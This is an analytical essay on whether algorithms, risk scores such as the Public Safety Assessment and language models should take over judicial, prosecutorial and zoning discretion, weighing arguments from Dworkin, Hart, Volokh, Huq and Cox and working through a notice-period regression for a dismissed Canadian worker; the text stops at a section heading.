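# Algorithms in place of judicial discretion, and who oversees them

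## Judicial discretion and the ways software can take it over

Judicial discretion is a judge's authority to choose among the outcomes the law permits by weighing the circumstances of the case. Prosecutors have similar authority over criminal charges, and local zoning boards have it over building permits. Software can now do part of this work by applying a formula, predicting what a court or a defendant will do, or writing a ruling from the case file. How much discretion passes to the software depends on how much the law left open and how free the official is to disagree with the output.

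### A worker, a suspect and a homeowner

If a Canadian employer dismisses a 56-year-old worker after eighteen years without alleging misconduct, employment statutes entitle her to a minimum period of notice. Unless her contract validly provides otherwise, the common law (the law that judges have built up case by case) also entitles her to "reasonable notice", or pay in its place. The reasonable notice period is often longer than the statutory minimum because it is meant to give her time to find comparable work, according to the law firm McMillan. No statute sets the number of months, and *Legal Myths* (Lefebvre, 2015) reports that courts across Canada have emphatically rejected the popular rule of thumb of one month per year of service. In the leading decision, *Bardal v. Globe and Mail* (1960), the court said that "there can be no catalogue laid down" for particular classes of job (quoted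 by HR Law Canada). Judges must consider the character of the employment, the length of service, the employee's age and the availability of similar work, and they decide how much weight to give each factor.

A prosecutor in England deciding whether to charge a seventeen-year-old boy whom a shop's camera recorded stealing a phone applies the Crown Prosecution Service's *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*, whose eighth edition sets a two-stage test. The evidential stage requires a realistic prospect of conviction, which means that a reasonable court, properly directed, would be more likely than not to convict. A case that fails this stage must stop, however serious the allegation. Judging whether a witness is credible takes some skill, but the standard is fixed. The public interest stage is much looser, with seven questions about the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, the harm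 to the victim, the suspect's age and maturity, the effect on the community, whether prosecution is proportionate, and whether sources of information need protection. The list is not exhaustive, the weight of each question varies with the facts, and a single factor may outweigh several that point the other way. In this case the evidence is strong and the boy's age counts against prosecution, but the Code does not specify how much weight his age should carry.

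Suppose a homeowner in an American town wants to extend her kitchen. A local ordinance requires walls to stand ten feet from the boundary, and her plan leaves seven, so the building official refuses the permit. This decision takes only arithmetic. She can then appeal to a local zoning board, which in most such towns may grant a variance, a permission to depart from the ordinance, if applying it strictly would cause hardship because of something peculiar to the lot. Her lot slopes steeply at the back, so she can build only at the side. The board must decide whether that is hardship in the legal sense, and whether the neighbour's lost light outweighs it.

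### Discretion, rules and standards

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut because discretion exists only as "an area left open by a surrounding belt of restriction". The comparison is useful because it raises the question of what the belt consists of. A zoning board, for example, may excuse a three-foot shortfall because the land slopes, but not because the owner is a friend of the chairman.

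Dworkin also distinguished two weak senses of "discretion" from a strong one. In the first weak sense, an official has discretion when she must use judgment to apply the standards that bind her. For example, a sergeant ordered to pick his five most experienced men must judge which men those are. In the second weak sense, an official has discretion when nobody can overturn her decision, as with a baseball umpire's call at second base. In the strong sense, an official has discretion when the authority that granted it set no standard for the choice, as when the sergeant may pick any five men. Even then, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes summarising the article, others can criticise the choice as stupid or unfair, but they cannot say that the sergeant disobeyed his orders.

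Dworkin was arguing against H. L. A. Hart, who held that judges have to make new law where the existing rules don't settle a case. Dworkin replied that legal principles still bind judges in these hard cases, so they have discretion only in the weak sense. Philosophers still argue about this. If Dworkin is right, there is a correct period of notice for the dismissed worker, even if it is hard to find, and a program's answer can be more or less accurate. If Hart is right, several answers are lawful, and a program that selects one makes a choice that somebody needed authority to make. Hart's view seems to fit the prosecutor's seven questions better, since the Code does not rank them, while either view could fit the *Bardal* factors.

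A rule is a legal test whose content is fixed before the case arises, such as a speed limit. A standard, such as "reasonable notice", gets its content only when a judge applies it to a case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by whether the law gets its content before or after people act, and warned against confusing this with the distinction between simple and complex law. A formula with forty inputs is still a rule, even though software can take so many facts into account that its output looks like a judgment on the individual case. If the weights were set before a worker lost her job, and the court has to accept the result, the court has applied a very detailed rule to her.

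### What goes in, what comes out, and who chose

The simplest kind of program encodes a fixed scale, which is a table or formula set by law that turns a few facts into an award or penalty. Suppose a statute grants one week's notice per year of service, up to eight weeks. The program takes the worker's start and end dates and calculates the number of weeks. The legislature made the main choices, the rate and the cap, and anyone can read them in the statute.

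Whoever writes the code still has to make smaller choices, such as whether a year of unpaid leave counts as service, or whether two seasonal contracts with a gap between them make one period of employment or two. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Automated decision-making in courts of law* records a 2024 public discussion in which the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observed that translating law into code involves "a lot of normative decisions" and that judges do not make them. The law professor Abdi Aidid, who spoke with her, gave the example of three disabled people in Arkansas who sued the state's Department of Human Services in 2019 because an automated system had excluded people from care that human decision-makers would have granted. He partly blamed the system's design, and thought that health professionals who knew the patients would probably have built something better.

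A statistical predictor works from records of past cases and takes one of two forms. An outcome predictor is a model fitted to past rulings that estimates what a court would decide. It takes the worker's age, job and years of service and returns an estimated number of months. A risk score estimates the chance that a person will be rearrested or miss a court date.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that many American courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial, has an unusually transparent method. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions, earlier failures to appear in court and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The program gives points for each factor and adds them up separately for three outcomes. Four factors count toward the total for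 missing a hearing, seven toward the total for a new arrest, and five toward the total for a new violent arrest. The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6, and the third becomes a "violence flag" that is either present or absent.

Several groups of people shaped those numbers. APPR credits the tool to the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, which in 2013 assembled 1.5 million records from nearly 300 jurisdictions. Only about half were usable. In the rest, the data were incomplete or the court had kept the person in custody, which made it impossible to observe whether they would have come back to court. Earlier judges therefore shaped the tool too, by deciding whom to release. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, says the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no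 event. The researchers seem to have rounded each factor's odds ratio, roughly the amount by which the factor multiplies the odds of the event, to a whole number to make scoring easier.

A model of this kind produces a probability, so somebody also has to choose the cut-off for "high risk". Lowering it from 35 per cent to 20 puts the label on more people who would never have reoffended, while raising it misses more of those who would have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative rather than empirical, which seems plainly right, because a court cannot work out from any amount of data how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime.

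Their review also models the software's prediction as a function of recorded facts, f(X), and the judge's as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for things the record omits, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε for noise, such as the judge's tiredness. Because of this noise, a judge who sees more than the software can still predict worse. When deciding, a judge may also weigh considerations other than the prediction, such as deterrence or retribution.

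The contested choice in building an outcome predictor is which rulings to train it on. In *AI, Judges and Judgement* (2023), the former British justice secretary Robert Buckland asked whether the builder of a tool for English tort cases should give landmark judgments extra weight, and whether the data should go back as far as *Mouse's Case* of 1608. He also said that if past judges had been unfairly hard on asylum seekers from Chad, a model trained on their rulings would reproduce that bias. Such a model could predict courts' decisions accurately even where those decisions misapplied the law.

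The third kind of software is a language model, an AI system trained on text. Given the dismissal letter, the contract, the pleadings and some instructions, it can write a ruling with reasons. Courts have begun to use such systems. With this kind of software, it is hardest to say who made the choices. The developer selected the training text and shaped the model's behaviour, and someone at the court wrote the instructions, but neither may ever have decided how much the age of 56 should count against eighteen years of service. The written reasons may discuss both factors but, unlike a table of points, they do not show what weights, if any, produced the result.

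### Advice, defaults and binding decisions

Each of these programs can have one of three degrees of power over a case. At the lowest, the output is advice, such as a score or a draft, which the prosecutor reads before making up her own mind. At the next, the output is a default that takes effect unless a human overrides it with a different decision. At the highest, the output is binding, and the person concerned can only appeal. Smuha and Aidid thought that binding output might be acceptable where little is at stake, as with parking tickets, or where both parties to a contract dispute agree to it.

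How much discretion software takes over does not depend on the kind of software. A coded scale can serve only as an aid to negotiation between a worker and her employer, and a language model could in principle issue binding rulings. The PSA is somewhere between advice and a default. APPR states that the PSA does not replace judicial discretion, yet every jurisdiction must first draw up a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. The *PSA Scoring App* computes the scores, applies the matrix and prepares the report. The judge can then accept the result with little further work, but must devise an alternative if she disagrees.

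A default that nobody overrides has the same effect as a binding decision. If a zoning board can reverse an automated refusal but never does so in two thousand appeals, the homeowner is no better off than if the board had no such power. A system's formal description is therefore a poor guide to where discretion lies. The override rate is a better guide, but a low rate may mean either that the software is usually right or that its users have stopped checking it. Studies have found that reviewers defer to machines in some settings. In American pretrial and sentencing decisions, however, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found frequent overrides and at most modest effects on what judges decided, which suggests that the scores have mostly remained advice there.

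Software that only advises a judge can still narrow the judge's discretion. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Karin Schwartz (2026), herself a judge, warns of "discretion flattening", in which persuasive AI analysis shrinks the space for independent judgment. An override rate would not show this, because a judge already persuaded by the AI's draft has nothing to override. Smuha proposes examining every step leading to a decision, including the supporting ones. Aidid observes that courts and agencies almost always adopt these tools "as an austerity measure", which also narrows discretion because an official with more cases and fewer colleagues has less time to disagree.

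### Who can see an error, correct it and answer for it

An overseer is a person or body with the power to inspect, correct or stop a decision system. Oversight raises four questions: who can see an error, who can correct it, who is accountable for it, and who checks those people.

For the suspect in England, the answers are reasonably clear when no software is involved. The prosecutor must keep the case under review, and the suspect's lawyer may send in evidence before or after charge. The prosecutor can change the charge or drop it, and the Crown Prosecution Service has final responsibility. The Attorney General, who is accountable to Parliament, superintends the head of the service, the Director of Public Prosecutions. The Crown Prosecution Service says the 1985 law that created it was meant to have lawyers in a single authority make this decision independently and consistently.

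How easily a lawyer can find an error in a risk score depends partly on how much is disclosed about the score. Suppose a clerk enters another man's conviction on the record of a defendant with the same name. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit scoring by hand, to avoid human error, but also require each report to show the defendant's result on all nine factors, so his lawyer can spot the false entry and the court can strike it out. The lawyer has less information with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts also use, because the company behind it publishes little about how it works.

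Suppose instead that the entries are right and one of the weights is wrong. Neither the lawyer nor the judge will notice, because the error shows up only when someone compares scores with outcomes over thousands of cases. This is a correlated error, meaning that the same mistake is repeated in every case because all of them rely on one system. If something makes the judge doubt a defendant's score, she can override it, but she cannot correct the weight for the next defendant. Her court also cannot redefine a factor that seems misleading, because APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) requires jurisdictions to use the researchers' definitions. The judge is accountable for the release decision and local officials are accountable for the matrix, but it is much less clear who is accountable to the defendant for the weight. APPR requires ongoing quality assurance, but only for accurate scoring and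 correct reporting, so a court could pass that check every year while correctly applying a faulty weight.

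## The argument for human discretion and the case against it

People who want a human to have the last word over software usually rely on an argument about the limits of rules. Written out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. General rules sometimes give the wrong result in cases that their makers did not foresee.
2. Justice then requires someone who can notice the misfire and depart from the rule.
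3. That person must give reasons for the decision and answer for it.
4. Software cannot do these things.
5. Human officials can, and they do them well enough to make up for the mistakes and unequal treatment that discretion brings.

If all five are true, a human with discretion should make the decision, or at least be free to override the software. Defenders of discretion often leave the last premise unstated, but the argument needs it. If judges were no better than programs at spotting an unusual case, the other premises would show only that neither judges nor programs do the job properly.

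Parts of this argument are factual. Researchers can count how often a rule fails in a given way and measure how well a judge or a program detects the failure. The claims that a dismissed worker deserves an exception, or a reasoned answer, are moral, and no experiment could establish them. A reasonable person might reject them, perhaps because she would accept a few unjust results in exchange for rules that everyone can read in advance. The premise about software is harder to classify. Whether a program can recognise an odd case is a factual question, and the answer may change with the next model. Whether it can answer for a decision depends on what "answer for" means. If it means paying compensation or correcting the error, a court or a company could do that on the program's behalf. But if somebody with a conscience has to take responsibility for the decision, a better program probably wouldn't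 help.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The first premise goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to use general terms, he wrote, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case, so the lawmaker writes the law for the usual case. In an unusual case, equity means correcting the law to match what the lawmaker would have decided had he known of it. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

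H. L. A. Hart made a related point in *The Concept of Law* (1961), which he called "open texture". A rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe where its words don't settle whether it applies. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but less clearly a child's electric toy car. Hart thought better drafting could not remove the problem, for two reasons. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they also haven't decided what they want in the cases they missed. In the park example, they decided that quiet mattered more than traffic, but never considered whether it mattered more than a child's fun.

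Hart's second reason is the more serious one for software. More data might help a program with unfamiliar facts, but it can't supply a decision that nobody made. On Aristotle's version, a program could at least try to estimate what the lawmaker would have said about the homeowner's sloping lot, but on Hart's version someone has to choose what the rule should mean there.

The fact that a rule clearly gives the wrong result in one case is not enough to show that officials should have the power to depart from it. Suppose a boundary rule gives an unjust result in 5 building applications out of 100. A board that can make exceptions corrects 4 of these, but it also grants 10 exceptions that it should have refused, to owners who were merely persistent or well connected. The town now has 11 bad results instead of 5. A more careful board would leave the town with fewer bad results than the rule alone,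 so the case for discretion depends partly on how officials actually behave.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend the premise about software in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and might never be. They also think software changes the decision itself, because it relies on what it can count and neglects the rest. In the dismissed worker's case, a model can easily use her age and years of service, but it may have no field for the fact that her employer had persuaded her to leave a secure job. This objection is good against an outcome predictor with a dozen inputs but weaker against a language model that can read the whole file, though such a model might still not give that fact sensible weight.

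### Volokh's test for an AI judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh rejects the idea that a judge must have the right sort of mind. He proposes ignoring how a program works and asking only whether its opinions are good enough. The paper is a thought experiment, and when he wrote it, Volokh thought there might never be a program that could write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity.

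To find out, Volokh would hold a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program competes with, say, ten average performers on ten tasks. A panel of experts grades the results without knowing which came from the computer, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. He calls this the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". The comparison group depends on the job, so a program proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

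For questions of law, the panel would consist of retired judges, and they would ask which opinions persuade them. Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness because experts disagree about what is correct, and one expert may find several answers defensible. Each of them can still report whether an opinion convinced her. (For questions of fact he wants a different test, using recorded testimony in cases where the truth later came out.)

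The program could work in two steps. In the dismissed worker's case, it would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible award, perhaps 14, 16, 18 and 20 months' pay. It would then estimate how persuasive the panel would find each opinion and issue the one it rates highest. Volokh concludes that anyone who can build a program to write good briefs has nearly built a judge.

Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. The program would start as a staff attorney, with a judge checking each draft. If judges almost never had to change the drafts, the court could promote the program and stop checking its work, as a law firm does when it makes an associate a partner. Businesses could try the program earlier by agreeing to AI arbitration. Volokh accepts that putting AI judges in American federal courts would generally require a constitutional amendment.

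The main philosophical objection comes from Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh quotes. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they distinguish following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it. They argue that a judge who follows the law grew up among people who use it and feels bound by it, while a program has no such history or commitment. Volokh responds by imagining two machines, Judge Hal, which applies encoded legal rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. He treats compassion the same way, since the panel can ask for compassionate judgments even if no machine is compassionate.

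Opponents can reply that writing the opinion is only part of a judge's work. She also questions witnesses, decides what happened, interprets ambiguous statutes in light of those facts, and gives the reasons on which she acted. On this view, a program that produces a convincing opinion has imitated only the last step, and more training won't help because judging is a different kind of activity. That seems right about what "judge" means now, but it doesn't show that a legal system would be wrong to change the meaning. Volokh, who wants an amendment, already agrees that the system would have to change it.

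A more practical difficulty is that Volokh's test measures average performance, while the argument for discretion concerns rare cases. Ten test cases, or even a thousand, may not include one like the homeowner's lot, so a program could pass and still fail whenever the rule gives the wrong result. The organisers could deliberately include some strange cases, but only ones they had thought of. Volokh acknowledges, citing other scholars, that programmers may not be able to code for equitable exceptions, and he says that a program that fails in such areas isn't ready.

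It also matters who has to find the opinion persuasive. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato in which one doctor persuades the patient to cooperate while treating him, and another simply treats him and leaves him more hostile. Plato's speakers prefer the first. Volokh's program is meant to persuade retired judges, which might not comfort the worker who loses, though human judges don't persuade every loser either.

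Volokh's argument is stronger on prejudice. An examiner can give a program the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race and clearing any memory of the first run. Nobody can do that reliably with a human judge. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*, expects AI justice to repeat the racism in the records it learns from. He adds that private companies keep their systems closed, so nobody can challenge the reasoning on appeal and the owner can change it in secret. If he is right about the secrecy, being able to test programs in principle helps defendants little. A government could refuse to use any system that outsiders can't test, though it would still have to fix whatever problems the tests found.

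Volokh himself worries most about hacking and hidden glitches. People can bribe or threaten human judges too, but a single program might decide every case in a jurisdiction, so a litigant who discovered that certain words in a brief improved the odds could exploit them everywhere. Such correlated errors are the weakness in his comparison with a law firm, because a program with poor judgment harms everyone who comes to court, not only one partner's clients.

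### How much human judges differ

Volokh's benchmark is the ordinary judge, so it matters how ordinary judges perform. The most useful studies come from courts that assign cases at random. Each judge there should get a similar mix of cases over time, so a lasting gap between two judges' average sentences must come mainly from the judges.

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) applied this method to American federal courts. In 1986–87, the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences was about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. Federal sentencing guidelines then tied each sentence to the offence and the defendant's record, and in 1988–93 the gap was about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months. The rules made judges' sentences more alike, but much of the difference remained.

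Averages understate how far judges can disagree about one defendant. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent identical files to fifty federal judges and asked what sentence each would give. In an extortion case, the answers ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. The judges knew no one would serve these sentences, so they may have been less careful.

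The gaps in asylum cases are larger still. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, compared grant rates among judges of the same immigration court. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. Looking at one nationality in one city removes much of the variation between cases. Applicants from the same country can still have very different stories and lawyers, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 83 percentage points.

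*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the best-known study, but its findings are the least secure. It examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. Many readers concluded that judges deny parole when they are hungry.

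Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out that the order of the cases was not random. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. These prisoners won about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with a lawyer. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for representation. Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that part of the drop could come from sensible planning. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will produce a run of refusals. Hunger may have some effect, but the fall from 65 per cent to zero is not a reliable measure of it.

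The sentencing and asylum studies weaken the fifth premise. If discretion were mainly a way of responding to unusual facts, judges with similar caseloads should have similar averages. But the studies don't show which judge was right. A program trained on all the Miami judges might give every Colombian applicant something close to the court's average, which would treat applicants equally without any assurance that the result was correct. Differences between judges also have the advantage of being visible. If everyone in a courthouse used the same program, an applicant would have no second judge to compare with the first.

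### A human decision or a better one

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) asks what could justify a legal right to have a person decide. European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

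Huq considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision. Human decisions might be more accurate across the population. They might let the person affected take part and offer her own reasons. A machine's way of deciding might be defective in itself, because it doesn't treat people as individuals or reason about them. Or machines might do wider harm, for example by shifting power in society. Huq finds that none of these supports a general right, partly because people already made judgments when they chose the machine's data and what it would predict. He argues that someone who demands a human decision really wants human judgment at a particular time, after the machine has been applied to her case.

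In place of that right, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent chance of missing court do miss it. Huq's term also covers due process, privacy and equality. A defendant's own judge can't correct a faulty weight in a risk score, but this right would let her challenge it.

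His examples include one that favors algorithms and one that favors human discretion. Flint, Michigan, had a model that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to residents who wanted people to choose where to dig, and crews found defective pipes at a far lower rate. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

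Huq thinks that giving everyone an appeal to a human, as Taylor's story suggests, could make things worse. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines a program that grades students, where the parents who appeal are mostly wealthy people whose children deserved their low marks. If the humans who hear the appeals are easily swayed, they will replace correct grades with wrong ones. He wants review to focus on how well the tool performs overall. That would have done little for Taylor, who needed someone to look at her file.

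Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), draws from Huq the general lesson that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. On this view, everything that defenders of discretion value, including fairness and attention to the individual, becomes a criterion for comparing human and machine decisions. It also follows that if the program's decision is better and the defendant has a right to it, a judge who insists on deciding for herself violates that right.

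The claim is persuasive where people agree on what counts as better, as they do about finding lead pipes. But Huq confines his discussion to high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare, and leaves out many matters that courts now settle by trial. He also says that machines should not decide where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision involves morally charged judgments. The zoning board's idea of hardship and the English prosecutor's public interest stage both seem to fall within that exception. So Huq, whom people often cite against human discretion, would still allow much of it in these two fields.

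### Judges who don't know what they ought to do

The case for human judges often rests on explanation. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that this gives humans no advantage, and then that the demand for a "better decision" fails as well. (Hercules is Dworkin's ideal judge, who always finds the right answer.)

She begins with two things people want when they ask for an explanation. The first is a description of the features and logic that actually produced the decision, which she calls the operative reasons. The second is a justification, or reasons why anyone should accept the decision. In an "aligned explanation", the two match. If a judge always ruled for attractive litigants and then wrote sound legal opinions, each opinion might justify its result, but the losers would still have a legitimate complaint.

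Modern software seems unable to provide this. Its workings may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or people may follow them without seeing why the factors it uses should matter. Tools that explain a model usually do so by building a simpler model that only approximates it.

Cox replies that good judges fail the same test. In her invented lawsuit, Turner, a security researcher, sees a runaway driverless car heading for a crowd. She hacks it and makes it swerve, and it hits Primo, a cyclist, who sues her. The judge finds two theories of what he ought to do equally likely to be right. Under the first, Turner must pay, because the law forbids using one person's body merely as a means of saving others. Under the second, public necessity is a complete defence. Under either theory, the ruling required by the other would be an obvious and serious mistake.

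| The judge's options | If the first theory is right (probability 0.5) | If the second theory is right (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
| Rule for Turner, citing public necessity | Obviously wrong | Right |
| Rule for Turner and admit to flipping a coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The judge may rationally flip a coin because the first two options are exactly balanced. He should not say so in his opinion, because both theories agree that the case is not a coin toss, so the third option is certain to be wrong. He therefore rules for Turner and writes about public necessity, giving respectable reasons that did not decide the case.

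Cox knows that a judge who flips a coin is an extreme example, but she argues that the same thing happens when a judge leans towards one theory, or settles his doubt by asking which party could better bear the loss. Her argument requires that the theories condemn any admission of doubt, which may be less common than she suggests. She accepts that judges sometimes write that a case is close, though she thinks they suffer for it. Still, she has shown that an honest and careful judge can have good reason to leave what really moved him out of his opinion.

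This makes the premise about giving reasons a weaker argument for human judges, but the duty to give reasons remains. A published justification is useful even if it didn't determine its author's decision, because a higher court can test it and lawyers can rely on it in the next case. A language model can also write one. The other half of the premise still favors the human judge, who signs the opinion and can be made to answer for it.

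Cox's second argument is against those who want the better decision, whoever makes it. They assume that designers know what "better" means or, if they don't, that they can pick an answer and build it in. Suppose the designers of a notice calculator are 60 per cent sure that notice exists only to give a worker time to find a job, and 40 per cent sure that long service earns something extra. If they pick the likelier view, the program will never award extra for long service, even where that would be a grave injustice on the other view and the extra pay would cost the employer very little. If two awards are equally good on the favoured view, the program might also choose the one that is worse on the other.

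The designers could tell the program to weigh both views, but then they would have to decide how much each choice should cover. Cox adapts a puzzle from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager to show why this is difficult. Suppose a worker can win only if her contract was valid and her employer broke it, and the judge takes three theories equally seriously. The first supports her on both points, the second only on validity, and the third only on breach. If the judge settles each point separately, she wins, because two of the three theories support her on each. If he asks who should win overall, she loses, because only the first theory supports her on both points.

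Cox has no general solution. For driverless cars she favours deciding in advance, because there is no time to deliberate in a crash. Courts may be different, since the point of a trial may be to face the hard case. This gives defenders of discretion a better argument than the one about explanation. When lawmakers and designers don't know what justice requires, it can be sensible to leave the question open until an actual worker is in court. However, this is only a reason to delay the decision, and the delay helps a human judge only if he uses it to think.

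### From equitable to codified justice

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) predict that AI will change people's values, which have so far been treated as fixed. They distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favours standardisation. Real courts mix the two. A review on the legal website Jotwell describes codified justice as the routine application of standard procedures to a set of facts, and notes that Re and Solow-Niederman don't regard it as new.

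Courts would first adopt software where it works best, on measurable facts, because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. Lawyers and the public would get used to speed and uniformity and come to expect them. The remaining human judgment would then start to look like a source of delay, and lawmakers would rewrite the law to remove it. For example, the law of murder in some places requires that the killer had a "malignant heart", which a program can't easily measure. If the program handled everything else well, a legislature might redefine murder in terms of facts the program could measure, and the trial would no longer address the moral question.

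Re and Solow-Niederman expect such a system to be harder to understand and more alienating. They think dividing the work between humans and machines has its own problems, and they place most hope in governments taking a larger role in shaping the market for these products.

This would affect the moral premises of the argument for discretion. If people stopped expecting anyone to consider their particular circumstances, fewer would complain when nobody did, and surveys would show public satisfaction. Volokh expects attitudes to soften and is not troubled by this. He cites American polls in which approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26 per cent in 1969 to 60 per cent in 1978. But people may change their minds because they have found their fears mistaken or because they have forgotten what they lost, and polls don't show which.

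A legal system can recover discretion after giving it up, but the old inconsistency between judges is likely to return too. American federal sentencing moved sharply towards codified justice with the guidelines of 1987, then partly back in 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Crystal Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that sentencing differences between judges roughly doubled afterwards.

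### What the three practice areas can test

Wrongful-firing suits can be used to test how often rules go wrong, because some legal systems calculate the award by formula and others leave it to judges. If a formula regularly awards too little to workers whose situation its drafters overlooked, that supports the first premise. A model that predicts judges' awards offers another check. If it can predict most awards closely from age, job and length of service, judges are mostly applying a pattern that someone could write down, and unusual cases are few. The awards it gets badly wrong would still be worth examining, since they should include the cases where a judge noticed something unusual.

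Researchers can study prosecutions to learn whether officials use discretion well. They can compare prosecutors or judges who handle similar cases, and they can check whether overriding a risk score leads to better results than following it, at least for defendants the court released.

Zoning appeals are perhaps the most direct test of the power to depart from a rule, because a variance is permission to depart from the zoning ordinance. A board's records can show how often owners claim that the ordinance produced a bad result in their case, whether the board gives reasons, and whether owners of similarly sloped lots get the same answer. Automated plan checks also test the premise about software, because researchers can see whether the program refers an unusual lot to a human or simply refuses the permit.

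None of the three can settle the moral premises. Even if a formula for notice proved as accurate as judges on average, and much cheaper, a legislature would still have to decide whether the occasional worker whom the formula treats unjustly has a right to put her case to someone who can depart from it.

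## Wrongful-firing suits and formulas for the award

Canadian judges have awarded reasonable notice in thousands of rulings, so researchers can check how closely the awards follow a pattern. *Bardal v. Globe and Mail* gave judges four factors to consider but no weights for them. The court awarded twelve months' notice to an advertising director whom the newspaper had dismissed after about sixteen years, but its judgment contains no calculation that another judge could repeat with different facts. An outcome predictor is meant to estimate the missing weights from past awards.

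### Turning rulings into numbers

For *Predicting Employment Notice Period with Machine Learning*, Dahan, Touboul and colleagues (2020) collected 1,391 rulings from every province except Quebec, which has a separate civil-law system. Legal analysts read each ruling and recorded fourteen features, including the *Bardal* factors, the judge's name, the worker's gender and the number of months awarded.

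Some of these features required judgment. The analysts graded the availability of similar work from 1 to 5. A cashier scored 1, because such jobs were scarce and exposed to automation, while waiters and engineers could both score 5. The analysts sorted jobs into only two kinds, managerial and operational, and counted skilled or technically demanding posts as managerial. Where a judge had written only that a worker was in his "late 40s", they entered 47.5. A fact with no column, such as a broken promise of promotion, could appear only in a comments field.

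The median award was ten months, and the median worker had served nine years. Fifteen per cent of the awards were for exactly twelve months and another 9.5 per cent for exactly six, which suggests that judges like round numbers.

### One worker's award

The simplest model uses length of service alone. It assumes that notice in months, T, depends on years of service, D, through a straight line:

T = a + bD

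The standard fitting method, ordinary least squares, finds the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual awards. Dahan and colleagues fitted the line to 80 per cent of their cases and tested it on the rest. The fitted line was roughly T = 5.4 + 0.5D, or about five and a half months plus two weeks for each year of service.

For the 56-year-old worker dismissed after eighteen years, this gives 5.4 + 9, or 14.4 months. The popular rule of one month per year would give her eighteen. The two methods agree at about eleven years of service. The rule gives less than judges typically award for shorter service and more for longer service. The courts that rejected it were therefore right that one month per year is the wrong figure, although judges do rely heavily on length of service.

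The formula ignores her age. Dahan and colleagues found that predictions from length of service alone were on average 1.1 months too low for people aged fifty to sixty. Correcting for this would raise her predicted award to about 15.5 months. The predictions were also about 0.75 months too low for managers and 0.9 months too high for operational workers, so her figure would be a little over 16 months if she was a manager and about 14.5 if she was an operational worker. Adding corrections like this is crude because the factors overlap. Managers, for instance, tend to have served longer and to be better qualified. A regression on all the factors at once accounts for the overlap, and half of its predictions fell within 2.05 months of the actual award.

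If she earned $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month, an error of 2.05 months would come to about $10,250 on an award of $70,000 to $80,000. For a quarter of workers the error was larger than 3.59 months, or about $18,000 at her salary. She could still use a prediction this rough to see that an offer of eight months is probably too low, but not to decide whether to hold out for sixteen when the employer offers fourteen. Dahan and colleagues built a free website, MyOpenCourt, to give workers without lawyers this kind of estimate.

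### Why more complex models gained so little

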